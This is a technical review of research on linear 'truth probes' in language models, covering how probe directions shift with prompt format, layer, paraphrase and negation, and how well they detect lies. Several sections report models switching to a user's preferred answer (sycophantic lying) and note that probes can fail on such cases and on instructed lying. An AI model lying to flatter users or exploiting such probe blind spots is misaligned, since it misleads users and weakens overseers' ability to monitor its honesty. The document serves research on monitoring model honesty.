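Most studies of generated sentences give the model each sentence by itself. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts the question "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and the word "Answer:" after it. For the plain, negated and joined city sentences, the probe directions from the two formats were almost at right angles. Probes trained on the bare sentences also lost accuracy on the prompted ones, with sharp drops at some layers for the plain and negated sentences. Different wordings of the question gave similar probe directions.

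Several control prompts help to separate the effect of the question from that of the answer cue.

| Before the sentence | After the sentence | Direction compared with the bare sentence | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | closely aligned | not reported |
| random words, or "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | low similarity | about the same as for bare sentences |
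| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | lowest similarity | better from equations to city facts |

The question alone changed little. The cue "Answer:" changed the direction even when it followed meaningless words, probably because the probe then reads a token where the model is about to reply. Transfer improved only when the prompt included both. Probes trained on one-step equations then had an average AUROC of 1.0 on the three simpler city tasks, and those trained on two-step equations, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. The prompt did not help with long lists.

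The change may occur because the question leads the model to compute a more general judgement of correctness, or because the probe detects the answer the model is about to give, which has the same form for sums and cities. Poulis and colleagues did not record the model's answers, so their controls don't distinguish these explanations. In either case, a direction trained on bare sentences may not be the one that matters when somebody asks the model a question.

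### Whether the two directions are a stage in processing

Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance along t_G and t_P at each layer. At layer 7 it was about 0.10 for t_G and 0.38 for t_P. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed in a closely related model, it was about 0.33 for each. By layer 16 the share along t_G was larger and the share along t_P was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth in language models.

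Marks and Tegmark's results for LLaMA-2-13B fit this reading. The arrows for city sentences and their negations go from opposed to aligned across the model's layers, as the formula for d_A · d_N predicts if t_G overtakes t_P.

Researchers usually choose the layer where the gap between true and false activations is largest relative to their spread, which may also favour layers in the transition. If they measure the gap separately for affirmative and negated sentences, the average squared gap is 4(|t_G|² + |t_P|²), so lengthening either vector increases it. Suppose one layer has t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and a later one has t_G = (2, 0) and no t_P. With equal spread, the earlier layer scores higher, 20 to 16, although a probe trained there on affirmative sentences inverts on negated ones and a probe from the later layer doesn't.

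This bears on the difference between models that Bao and colleagues reported. They read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layers 12 and 13, near the point where the two directions are equally strong. Small differences between topics could then decide which ones score above an AUROC of 0.5, so passing four of six would be unsurprising. The model still matters, since Llama-2-7B has the same number of layers and failed every topic at about the same depth. In Llama-2-7B, t_G may overtake t_P at a later layer or never, and finding out would require a test at every layer.

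Probes on late layers can still fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b and found accuracies below 50% on negated facts. They used an older model, neural-network probes and the last word instead of the full stop, and any of these could account for the difference. Layers so close to the output may also be poor places to probe, because the model is computing its next word there. The evidence favours a transition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but for language models in general it is safer to train on both polarities and test on negated sentences at every layer.

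## Carrying a probe from generated sentences to other text

Ordinary text rarely looks like "The city of Paris is in France." A probe trained on such sentences may do badly on ordinary text for reasons that lie in the probe, in the model or in the labels of the new text:

- The probe learned the wording. The model marks truth the same way in both kinds of text, but the probe also relies on something found only in sentences built from the frame. More varied training data should help.
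- The model has no common truth direction. It marks truth along different directions in the two kinds of text, or marks it in only one of them. No choice of training data can then yield a direction that works everywhere.
- The new labels measure another property. They might record whether a speaker is lying, or whether a model answered a question correctly, and neither is the same as a sentence being true.

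Retraining the probe on the new text is a simple check. If the retrained probe also fails, this kind of probe can't read a signal in the activations for that text, so the wording of the old training set can't be the whole problem. If it succeeds, all three explanations are still possible. The researcher can then train on several kinds of text and test on a kind left out of training. If the probe works on the left-out kind, that is good evidence of a common direction, but if it fails, that might only mean the training data wasn't varied enough.

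### The same facts in other words

Haller and colleagues used retraining in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They took Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and three question datasets, with each question joined to one of its candidate answers, and changed the surface form of the text while trying to keep the facts the same.

| Change | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Typos | one to five random character insertions, deletions or substitutions |
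| Stray punctuation | an extra mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Word order | clauses flipped into the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars* |
| Translation | machine translation into French and Spanish |
| Negation | a program that adds "not" and so reverses the label |

They then trained new probes on each altered set, for ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. Another method, which needs no training, gives the model six solved examples and compares the probabilities it assigns to the answers "correct" and "incorrect" for a new sentence.

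Haller and colleagues put all the changes on one scale by computing the average perplexity of each altered set and fitting a straight line that predicts AUROC from perplexity. A slope of 0 means that AUROC stays the same as the text becomes more unusual, and a steep negative slope means that it drops quickly. Perplexity is a proxy for how little a text resembles the model's training data. They checked this for OLMo, whose training data is public, and found a correlation of −0.69 between a set's perplexity and how often its six-token sequences occur in that data.

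The table gives the slopes for Azaria and Mitchell's sentences in five of the ten models.

| Model | Neural network probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |

On the unaltered sentences, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. The decline was steeper on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the network's slope in the same model was −1.76. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the decline. When Haller and colleagues kept only the questions the model answers correctly, the AUROC was higher throughout, but the slope was −0.67, about as steep as the −0.53 for all the questions.

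The slopes are a poor basis for comparing models, though. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a slope between two standardized variables equals their correlation and can't fall below −1, so at least one variable must be in other units. A slope also depends on how far perplexity rises. If two models both lose 0.10 of AUROC, but perplexity rises by 10 points for one and 5 for the other, the second slope is twice as steep. Large models tend to have lower perplexity, which could account for part of the 70B model's steep slope. A slope can also be flat because AUROC was low to begin with and had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the 1B Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for this reason, as its AUROC started at only 0.59.

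Some of the changes may also alter the facts in the sentences. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" has 34 characters, and five random edits would hit the final digit about one time in seven. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the unaltered sentences and used the same layer for the altered ones, so a signal that had moved to a later layer would have looked like a lost signal. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it lowered AUROC more than the other changes did at the same perplexity. The model may represent truth less clearly in French and Spanish, or the translation program may have garbled sentences such as "The llama has a diet of herbivore". The second possibility is worth checking because Bürger and colleagues found that adding German translations produced no new large component.

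Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two probes. Haller and colleagues infer that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated sentences come from the trained probe and not from the model's representation. But a probe retrained only on negated sentences could score just as well by using association alone, because association still predicts every label with the sign reversed. A model that stored only association would therefore give the same result. To rule this out, a single probe would have to classify affirmative and negated sentences together.

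Each test used a new probe, so the results are evidence about the model rather than about how well a probe transfers. They support part of the second explanation, because the truth signal itself weakens as text becomes stranger. A probe trained on clean sentences would presumably lose at least as much performance on the altered ones. The strongest changes, such as a punctuation mark every five characters, are rare in real use. Haller and colleagues would have preferred natural paraphrases, but found it hard to automatically generate ones that kept the meaning and were unusual enough.

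### Claims from other collections

Even a small change of frame visibly changes the activations. The company sentences that Marks and Tegmark took from Azaria and Mitchell use three frames, and when their activations are plotted on the top two principal components, they form three clusters, one for each frame. Wording is therefore one of the largest sources of variation in that set, as truth is in the sets with a single frame.

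Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on two collections they had not generated. For CounterFact, they kept the entries that form complete sentences, paired each true version with one of the false versions the collection suggests, and added a full stop. This gave 31,960 sentences, such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." For CommonClaim, they kept the statements that the human labellers agreed on and removed surplus true ones, which left 4,450.

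CounterFact sentences resemble sentences generated from a frame, while CommonClaim is closer to ordinary writing. A CounterFact sentence usually has one subject and one attribute, like a row of a table, although the set covers many kinds of fact. In CommonClaim, one statement labeled true is that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable, and one labeled false is that platypuses are not venomous, "contrary to popular belief". Whether a tomato is a vegetable depends on whether the speaker means botany or cooking, so even unanimous labels can be doubtful.

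For each test set, Marks and Tegmark compared the transferred probes with a probe trained on that set itself. This retraining check matters most on these two collections, because even Long and colleagues' linear probes, which were trained on them, only partly separated true from false statements. A probe trained on city sentences can't be expected to do much better. Only the accuracy it loses relative to a probe trained on the collection is evidence that it learned the wording of the city sentences.

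Sentences that a model wrote itself are less like those made from a frame. A probe's failure on them can come largely from its threshold. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifiers on sentences by OPT-6.7b, a new threshold raised accuracy from 62% to 71%, the same as the classifiers' average on a left-out topic of generated sentences. In an early version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark also noted that many of their training sets did not determine the best threshold, and they left the problem for later work.

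The match at 71% is rough because fewer than 245 sentences were left for scoring, so chance alone could move the accuracy by six percentage points or more either way. The result fits the first explanation best, because part of the loss disappeared without any change to the direction the classifier had learned. Judges decided whether each sentence was true, so the labels matched the intended property.

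### Eighteen datasets and three kinds of prompt

The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* (mishajw, 2024) tested transfer in Llama-2-13b-chat across a wider range of tasks, using 18 datasets from three earlier papers.

| Source of the datasets | Number | How the text is worded |
|---|---|---|
| Work on contrast-consistent search | 8 | a passage or question, two choices, then one of the choices as the answer |
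| Work on representation engineering | 5 | a question and an answer, then "The probability of the answer being plausible is" |
| Marks and Tegmark | 5 | bare statements built from a frame |

In the first group, a "true" answer may be the right category for a news article or the right sentiment for a film review. Mishajw trained 1,440 probes, one for each combination of eight training methods, 18 datasets and 10 layers, and tested them all on every dataset. Each probe was trained on 400 examples and read at the last token.

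The score is recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes averaged above 80%. The best one, a mean-difference probe trained at layer 21 to check the categories of encyclopedia entries, averaged 92.8%. Mishajw takes this as evidence that the model has one general notion of truth, but notes that it might instead have several closely correlated representations of truth.

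Recovered accuracy can make a weak probe look good. If the best probe on a dataset is right 99% of the time, recovering 80% of that means an accuracy of 79%. If the best probe is right only 62.5% of the time, recovering 80% means an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing. A commenter raised a similar worry, and Mishajw replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but the post does not list them.

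Probes trained on the frame-built sets transferred worse than those trained on either of the other groups, except that the pairs of city statements joined by "and" were the best training set of all 18. Their reference accuracy was 99.3%, so an easy target doesn't explain the result.

Mishajw suggested that probes might overfit to the token at which the truth of the text is settled. A country's name or a chosen answer settles it at or near the end, whereas the sets from representation engineering add a further phrase after the answer. Marks, who joined the discussion, suggested that negated sentences in the training data might be responsible instead. Mishajw had merged the city sentences, Spanish words and number comparisons with their negations, but not the "and" and "or" sentences, a detail lost from the post during editing. Marks had found with the 13B model that adding negated sentences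 helped mainly on other negated sentences, and usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse. For example, city sentences alone transferred better to the Spanish words than cities and negations together.

Marks's account fits the success of the "and" sentences but not the weaker results with the "or" sentences, which were also unmerged. He said that the "or" sentences had never transferred well in his work and that he didn't know why. He guessed that the "and" sentences help to identify truth as something more than correct recall. This is plausible, because a probe that checks only one of the two cities is right on only 79% of these sentences.

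The prompt could also matter. The frame-built statements are the only group without a question, and Poulis and colleagues later found that adding a question and an answer cue rotates the probe's direction by almost 90 degrees. Under all of these suggestions, the problem lies in the wording of the training text. The 36% of probes that do transfer are also evidence against at least the strong form of the second explanation, because a model without any common direction shouldn't produce them. Putting the city sentences into the other groups' prompts, with and without negations, would separate the suggestions, but nobody in the discussion ran that experiment.

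The covariance correction transferred worst of the eight methods. Marks had seen the same pattern, in which the correction helped on held-out sentences from the training dataset but hurt elsewhere.

### Whether the model answered correctly

In ordinary use, a researcher may want to know whether a model's own answer is right. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to predict this. Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from seven collections, and a language model judged each answer against a reference. The collections cover general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The main results come from the last layer of the Qwen model, at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar for the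 other models, an earlier layer and the preceding token.

Probes transferred within the general-knowledge collections but lost much of their AUROC on most other pairs of collections. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was mostly below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When probes were restricted to few of the 3,584 numbers in an activation, two probes usually shared less than 15% of the numbers they used, compared with more than 30% for the pairs that transferred.

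Calling some of these directions "orthogonal" is an overstatement. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates a real but partial overlap. The drop in AUROC is more direct evidence.

The next experiment tested whether variety helps. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six collections and tested it on the seventh, and it still did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. They then looked for the best weighted sum of the six separate probes,

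θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

choosing the weights α with labelled answers from the seventh collection. This also fell short, so the direction for the seventh collection has a part that none of the other six supplies. A more complex classifier, with 16 small networks and a layer that decides which ones to use for each input, did no better than a linear probe.

Azizian and colleagues tried to set each probe's threshold so that the probe would accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in a new collection. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average and 69% or more in the worst fifth of the tests. The most cautious threshold-setting method lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

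These results are the best evidence here that there is no common direction, but their labels mark whether a model answered a question correctly, which differs from what a truth probe is trained on. Recognising the city in a generated sentence does not help a probe predict its label. But a model normally gives one answer per question, so a probe can do well by recognising easy questions without judging the answers. What makes a biology question easy may have little in common with what makes a word problem easy, so such directions would probably differ. Marks and Tegmark exclude the correctness of answers to questions from their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value on their definition. They also exclude dishonest expressions of opinion and false statements made because an instruction asked for them.

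The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks a common truth direction or whether correctness is a different property in each task. Giving each question both a right and a wrong answer, as the forum study did, would prevent the question's difficulty from being a cue to correctness.

### Lies, flattery and five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides of this dispute are partly right. In their view, a model has some truth directions that work across many kinds of text, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. They tested this mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five kinds of statements.

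| Kind of truth | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | Gemini-3-Pro |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" | an existing set of moral judgements |

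Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, in true and false pairs, and the researchers removed unclear ones by hand. The fifth set has 4,000 short texts. None of these statements comes from a table, and their wording varies much more than that of sentences built from a frame.

A linear probe trained on any one kind of truth transferred well to the other four, which is strong evidence against each kind having only its own direction. But one model wrote four of the sets, and if its false statements share some pattern, a probe could use that pattern across all four. Ying and colleagues list this risk among their limitations. Transfer also held for the ethical statements, which come from elsewhere, so such a pattern is less likely to explain everything.

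Two further sets defeated these probes, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- For sycophantic lying, the model first answered science and mathematics questions without any context. It then got the same questions from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. Cases in which the model switched to the user's answer count as lies, and each is matched with a case in which it kept its own.
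- For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues reused Azaria and Mitchell's statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A false statement now does what the user asked for, so it counts as honest, and a true one counts as a lie.

The inverted set is the clearest case of labels that track a property other than literal truth. Its labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 0 and a perfect detector of disobedience would have an AUROC of 1. The score of 0.55 is far from both. Probably either the instruction changes the activations enough to weaken the signal, or the probe responds to a mixture of the two properties. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so its direction is partly the truth direction with the sign reversed.

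Results on sycophancy are harder to interpret because the label records whether the model changed its answer, not whether the new answer is wrong. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have good reason, since an expert's opinion is evidence. In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, before they were trained as chat assistants, probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions it was 0.62 and 0.59. The labels follow the same rule in both versions, so the drop suggests that the later training pushed the representations of sycophancy and the other kinds of truth apart. A researcher who checks a probe on the base model could therefore overestimate how well it will work on the chat model.

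### What a probe trained on everything can show

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets, including both kinds of lying, and it did well on every set. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind of text doesn't find it, which is the first explanation.

A single probe can work on two kinds of text even if the model has no signal common to both. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. Truth in factual statements moves the first number by +1 or −1 and leaves the second at 0, while honesty towards a flattering user moves only the second. The two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, and a probe along either one fails on the other kind of text. But a probe with weights w = (1, 1) classifies both kinds perfectly, because it adds the two separate signals.

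Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their collections did about as well as the plain sum of seven probes trained separately. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. Whether a probe uses a general direction or a sum of specific ones hardly matters for monitoring kinds of text that were in the training data, but it matters for a new kind of lie, because the sum would not include a signal that was absent from that data. Leaving one kind out of training at a time would test this, and Azizian and colleagues' probes did poorly on such a test.

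The two studies also measure angles differently. Ying and colleagues argue that an ordinary cosine is misleading, because activations with 8,192 numbers vary along fewer than 100 directions, and the rest mostly adds noise to a probe's weights. Their alternative is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations. For example, take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and suppose that the first number in an activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The new measure gives (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the number on which they disagree hardly varies.

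This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test activations. One of those probes was trained on the test set and classifies it almost perfectly, so a probe with closely matching scores will also classify it well. The measure explains why an ordinary cosine can make related probes look unrelated, perhaps including some in Azizian and colleagues' study, but it can't predict transfer to unlabeled text.

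Removing directions gives better evidence that there is a range of them. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on the logical statements to 100% on a set about insider trading. After they had removed these shared directions, and others shared by several sets, new probes could still classify the set they were trained on but were close to guessing on the others. A probe trained on one kind of statement can therefore pick up a mixture of shared and specific directions. Bürger and colleagues likewise found that a direction that worked only for city sentences remained after they removed the two general ones.

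In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the shared direction lowered the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 7% on 1,024 factual questions, while adding directions specific to one set raised it by about 5% on average. Both effects are small, and the shared direction came partly from the sycophancy set, which has little to do with factual recall. The shared direction may be enough to detect falsehoods without playing any part in how the model produces its answers.

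## Adding variety and difficulty to generated sets

Probes trained on sentences built from frames often lose accuracy on other text. Several researchers have tried to fix this by choosing false entries that are harder to spot, replacing the framed sentences with a model's own answers, or combining many datasets. Another option is to write the facts of one table in several frames. All of these changes give up some of the control that a generator offers.

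### Plausible false entries

Servedio and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got similar results. On the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, their classifier's accuracy was 64%, compared with 62% originally. After they chose a new threshold, it was 73%, compared with 71%. Their criticisms concern the sentences in the data. Besides the absurd false entries, the columns with few possible values and the facts that a model may not know, they object to the fixed sentence frames and the tables themselves. Fixed frames allow little variety of expression, so a classifier may not work on freer text, and a model might never write sentences like those made from a table.

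Their first remedy keeps the tables and frames but uses the model under study to choose the false entries. The method relies on perplexity. If the model gives the n tokens of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

PP = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A sentence in which every token has a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, whatever its length. The filter for unknown facts comes first, with a cut-off of 10%. For each fact that passes, the program compares the sentences made from every value in the column and

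1. keeps the false sentences whose perplexity is below 1.1 times that of the true one,
2. rescales the perplexities to run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), gives each remaining sentence the weight e^(−rescaled perplexity), and divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities, and
3. takes the ten most probable sentences at most, cuts them to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 0.9, and draws one.

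Suppose a column has 100 values, the true sentence has a perplexity of 20, and the false ones have perplexities of 18, 21, 21.8, 25 and so on up to 68. Only the first three are below the limit of 22. Their rescaled perplexities are 0, 0.06 and 0.076, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the draw is almost even. The largest weight is always at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest, so the limit in step 1 affects which false value is chosen more than the weights do. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the random method produced "Cs" as the false symbol, and the new method produced "Tm".

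Step 1 could also remove facts to which the model assigns high probability. If a true and a false sentence both have eight tokens, the limit of 1.1 means the true one can be at most 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times as probable as the false one. If the model assigns high probability to a city's correct country, it may assign far less to every other country, which leaves no false sentence to draw. Servedio and colleagues don't say what the program does in that case. If it drops the fact, the new set is harder partly because the model assigns lower probability to the remaining facts.

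The table shows how much the set shrank for LLaMA2-7b and the classifiers' layer 16 accuracy on each topic after training without that topic.

| Topic | Original sentences | New sentences | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on new | Trained and tested on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 674 | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 876 | 336 | 88% | 79% | 80% |
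| Elements | 930 | 118 | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 116 | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 326 | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| All five | 5,472 | 1,570 | 83% | 74% | 77% |

About 13% of the facts about elements remained. The city topic shrank partly because Servedio and colleagues kept only the frame that names a city's country. With 116 sentences, chance alone can move an accuracy by about nine percentage points either way, so the results for elements and animals are rough.

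Random false entries made some of the original sentences too easy. Accuracy on animals, the topic with the termite-eating whale, fell by about 20 points on the new sentences, while accuracy on cities hardly changed. But the classifiers don't seem to have learned mainly to detect absurdity. If they had, they should have come close to guessing on plausible falsehoods, and the ones trained on the original data still averaged 74%. Training on plausible entries raised this to 77% at layer 16, made no difference at the last layer, and lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points at the three layers in between. With OPT-6.7b, the best average was 65% with the original training data and 64% with the new. The new set's small size may have limited its benefit, but these results give little support to the idea that random false entries were the main problem.

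### Training on a model's own answers

The second remedy replaces the frames with sentences that the models write themselves. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times in full sentences, such as "Guinevere was married to Arthur." GPT-4o mini then marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time, which gave almost 5,000 sentences for LLaMA2-7b. The questions come from 14 quiz websites, and Servedio and colleagues tested on each website after training probes on the other 13.

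The best average accuracy was 59% for LLaMA2-7b, again at layer 16, and 58% for OPT-6.7b. Choosing new thresholds did not help, and sentences made the same way from two other question collections gave similar results. With OPT-6.7b, classifiers trained on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences scored 54% to 58% on these answers, depending on the layer, and those trained on the answers themselves scored 56% to 58%. Retraining on the answers hardly helped, so the wording of the table sentences can't be the main reason for the failure.

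The choice of questions probably matters more. Keeping both right and wrong answers to each question prevents a probe from using the question's difficulty as a cue. But if a model gets a question right half of the time, its knowledge of the answer is uncertain, so its activations may contain only a weak signal of which answer is true. The 59% comes from such questions, and it doesn't show how a probe trained on tables would do on free text about facts that the model reliably gets right.

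Probes trained on more realistic data sometimes perform worse, even on a realistic test. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on 70% of their MMLU data and tested them on the rest. These probes generally had a lower AUROC on the exam questions than probes trained on simple factual statements. This may be because the exam questions include many facts the model doesn't know, which makes the difference between true and false answers harder to learn.

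### More sources

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, and gave each dataset both correct and incorrect examples. The datasets cover 17 kinds of task, such as question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. The researchers trained their probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the other eight, which came from three kinds of task not used in training. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token, rather than the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

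The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets with LLaMA2-7b-chat.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69% | 70% |
| The same, plus other datasets of the tested kind | 71% | 70% |
| The same, plus the tested dataset itself | 79% | 72% |

Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy on the same datasets. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did worse than that, and one trained on 41 datasets did somewhat better.

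Adding datasets improves accuracy much more than adding sentences. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14. Training on ten sentences from each dataset (about 410 in all) worked about as well as training on up to 800 from each (almost 33,000). But each new dataset changed the topic, format and task at once, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helps. Liu and colleagues also used only one prompt template for each dataset, so they did not test different wordings of the same facts.

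The number of sentences matters more in Wu and Wei's truth set, where the two sentences of a pair differ only in one entry. They measure a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and fit it with

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labelled sentences, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the floor is the lowest error that a model of that size can reach. For the Qwen2.5 models and the probe that reads every layer and token, B is 3,400 and the floor is 0.15 × N^(−0.22). A model with 7 billion parameters has a floor of about 0.10. The formula then predicts an AUROC of about 0.60 with 410 sentences and 0.89 with 32,800. Its predictions can be off by as much as 0.115.

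The two results are compatible. Wu and Wei's probe has about 100,000 weights at this size, and their last-token probe needs fewer labels. They also found that on many publicly available safety datasets, a probe is almost perfect after 32 examples, because the words alone give away the label. When the classes are that easy to tell apart, more examples add little. In Liu and colleagues' transfer test, the probe may be limited by how much the training tasks have in common with the test tasks, and extra sentences from the same training datasets can't change that.

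More tables of the same kind don't necessarily add useful variety. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes a probe trained on statements made from tables, following Marks and Tegmark and Bürger and colleagues. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on the test that separates truth from likelihood, but only 0.07 on the one that separates truth from obedience. Adding training examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction produced the best results on these tests. Dropping the table of element symbols and keeping only cities and translations made essentially no difference. In all three tables a true statement is also an acceptable reply, so a third table can't teach a probe to tell the two apart. Ying and colleagues also caution that new kinds of deception may evade even a probe trained on many kinds of text.

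### More frames for one table

A generator can add variety more easily by writing one table in several frames, such as "[city] is a city in [country]." and "[country] has a city called [city]." To make 2,000 sentences, a researcher could use one frame for 2,000 rows or twenty frames for 100 rows each. A probe learns different things from these two sets.

Suppose a statement's truth value moves an activation by +1 or −1 along a direction common to all frames, and by +2 or −2 along a direction specific to the frame. The directions are all at right angles, and the activation has random noise with variance 1 along each. With one frame, a mean-difference probe gives the common direction a weight of 1 and the frame's direction a weight of 2. With twenty frames, the common direction still gets a weight of 1, but each frame's direction gets only 0.1, because it carries a signal in only one sentence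 out of twenty.

| Training set | Accuracy on new rows, training frame | Accuracy on new rows, new frame |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, 2,000 rows | 99% | 67% |
| Twenty frames, 100 rows each | 86% | 82% |

In a new frame, the weights on the old frames' directions only add noise, and they add much more in the one-frame probe. A probe that used only the common direction would get 84% in any frame. The usual held-out score, on new cities in a training frame, would therefore be higher for the probe that transfers worse. If real models have no frame-specific signals, the number of frames makes no difference to transfer. The strength of such signals has to be measured.

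To answer it, a researcher would hold out both a frame and some rows, then compare a probe's score on the new cities in the training frames with its score on the same cities in the held-out frame. The difference is the effect of wording. If the held-out frame were tested on cities from the training data, the score would also reflect whatever the probe had memorised about them. Each frame should be held out in turn, since some may be harder than others.

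Held-out frames test a narrow kind of transfer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that its held-out templates test transfer only within one family of tasks. A city table written in twenty affirmative frames would have a similar limit, because a probe that detects association rather than truth would pass on every held-out frame. The set would still need negated copies.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison, with truth probes trained on the same table in one frame and in many. The closest work varies something else:

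- *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* changes the surface of the sentences and keeps the facts, but trains a new probe on each altered version.
- Poulis and colleagues vary the question put before a statement and find similar probe directions, but the statement itself keeps its frame.
- Wu and Wei write 37 kinds of fact in one frame each, so wording and kind of fact change together. Their sycophancy set puts each claim in ten wordings, as a user's remark with which the assistant agrees, but their main experiments vary the model and the number of labels, not the number of wordings.

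*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) takes a direction learned from TruthfulQA questions in models fine-tuned on wrong answers, and tests it on three kinds of paraphrase of 106 held-out questions. The AUROC falls from at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing a few words lowered it about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If the wording caused the drop, the milder change should have lowered it less. The change of questions may therefore matter more than the paraphrasing, and a fair baseline would be the same held-out questions in their original words.

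Research on fine-tuning whole models suggests that more templates help. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), models became more robust to new prompt templates as the number of training templates per dataset rose from one to an average of 6.3. However, Llama3.2-1B did better with two templates than with three, probably because the third was a poor one, and methods for picking good templates did not carry over between models. Unlike fine-tuning, training a probe doesn't change the model, so the probe can only use what the model's activations already contain.

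### What variety costs

Plausible false entries weaken the link between truth and likelihood but can leave the entries unbalanced. Servedio and colleagues found that the models consistently gave some values a lower perplexity, whatever the subject of the sentence. If "United States" is one of these values, too many false sentences will end with it, and a probe can learn to answer "false" when it appears. Drawing wrong countries by frequency largely avoids this. The false sentences also depend on the model that chose them, so different models are tested on different sentences. LLaMA2-7b has 118 sentences about elements and OPT-6.7b has 220, and a difference in accuracy between the models could come from the sentences.

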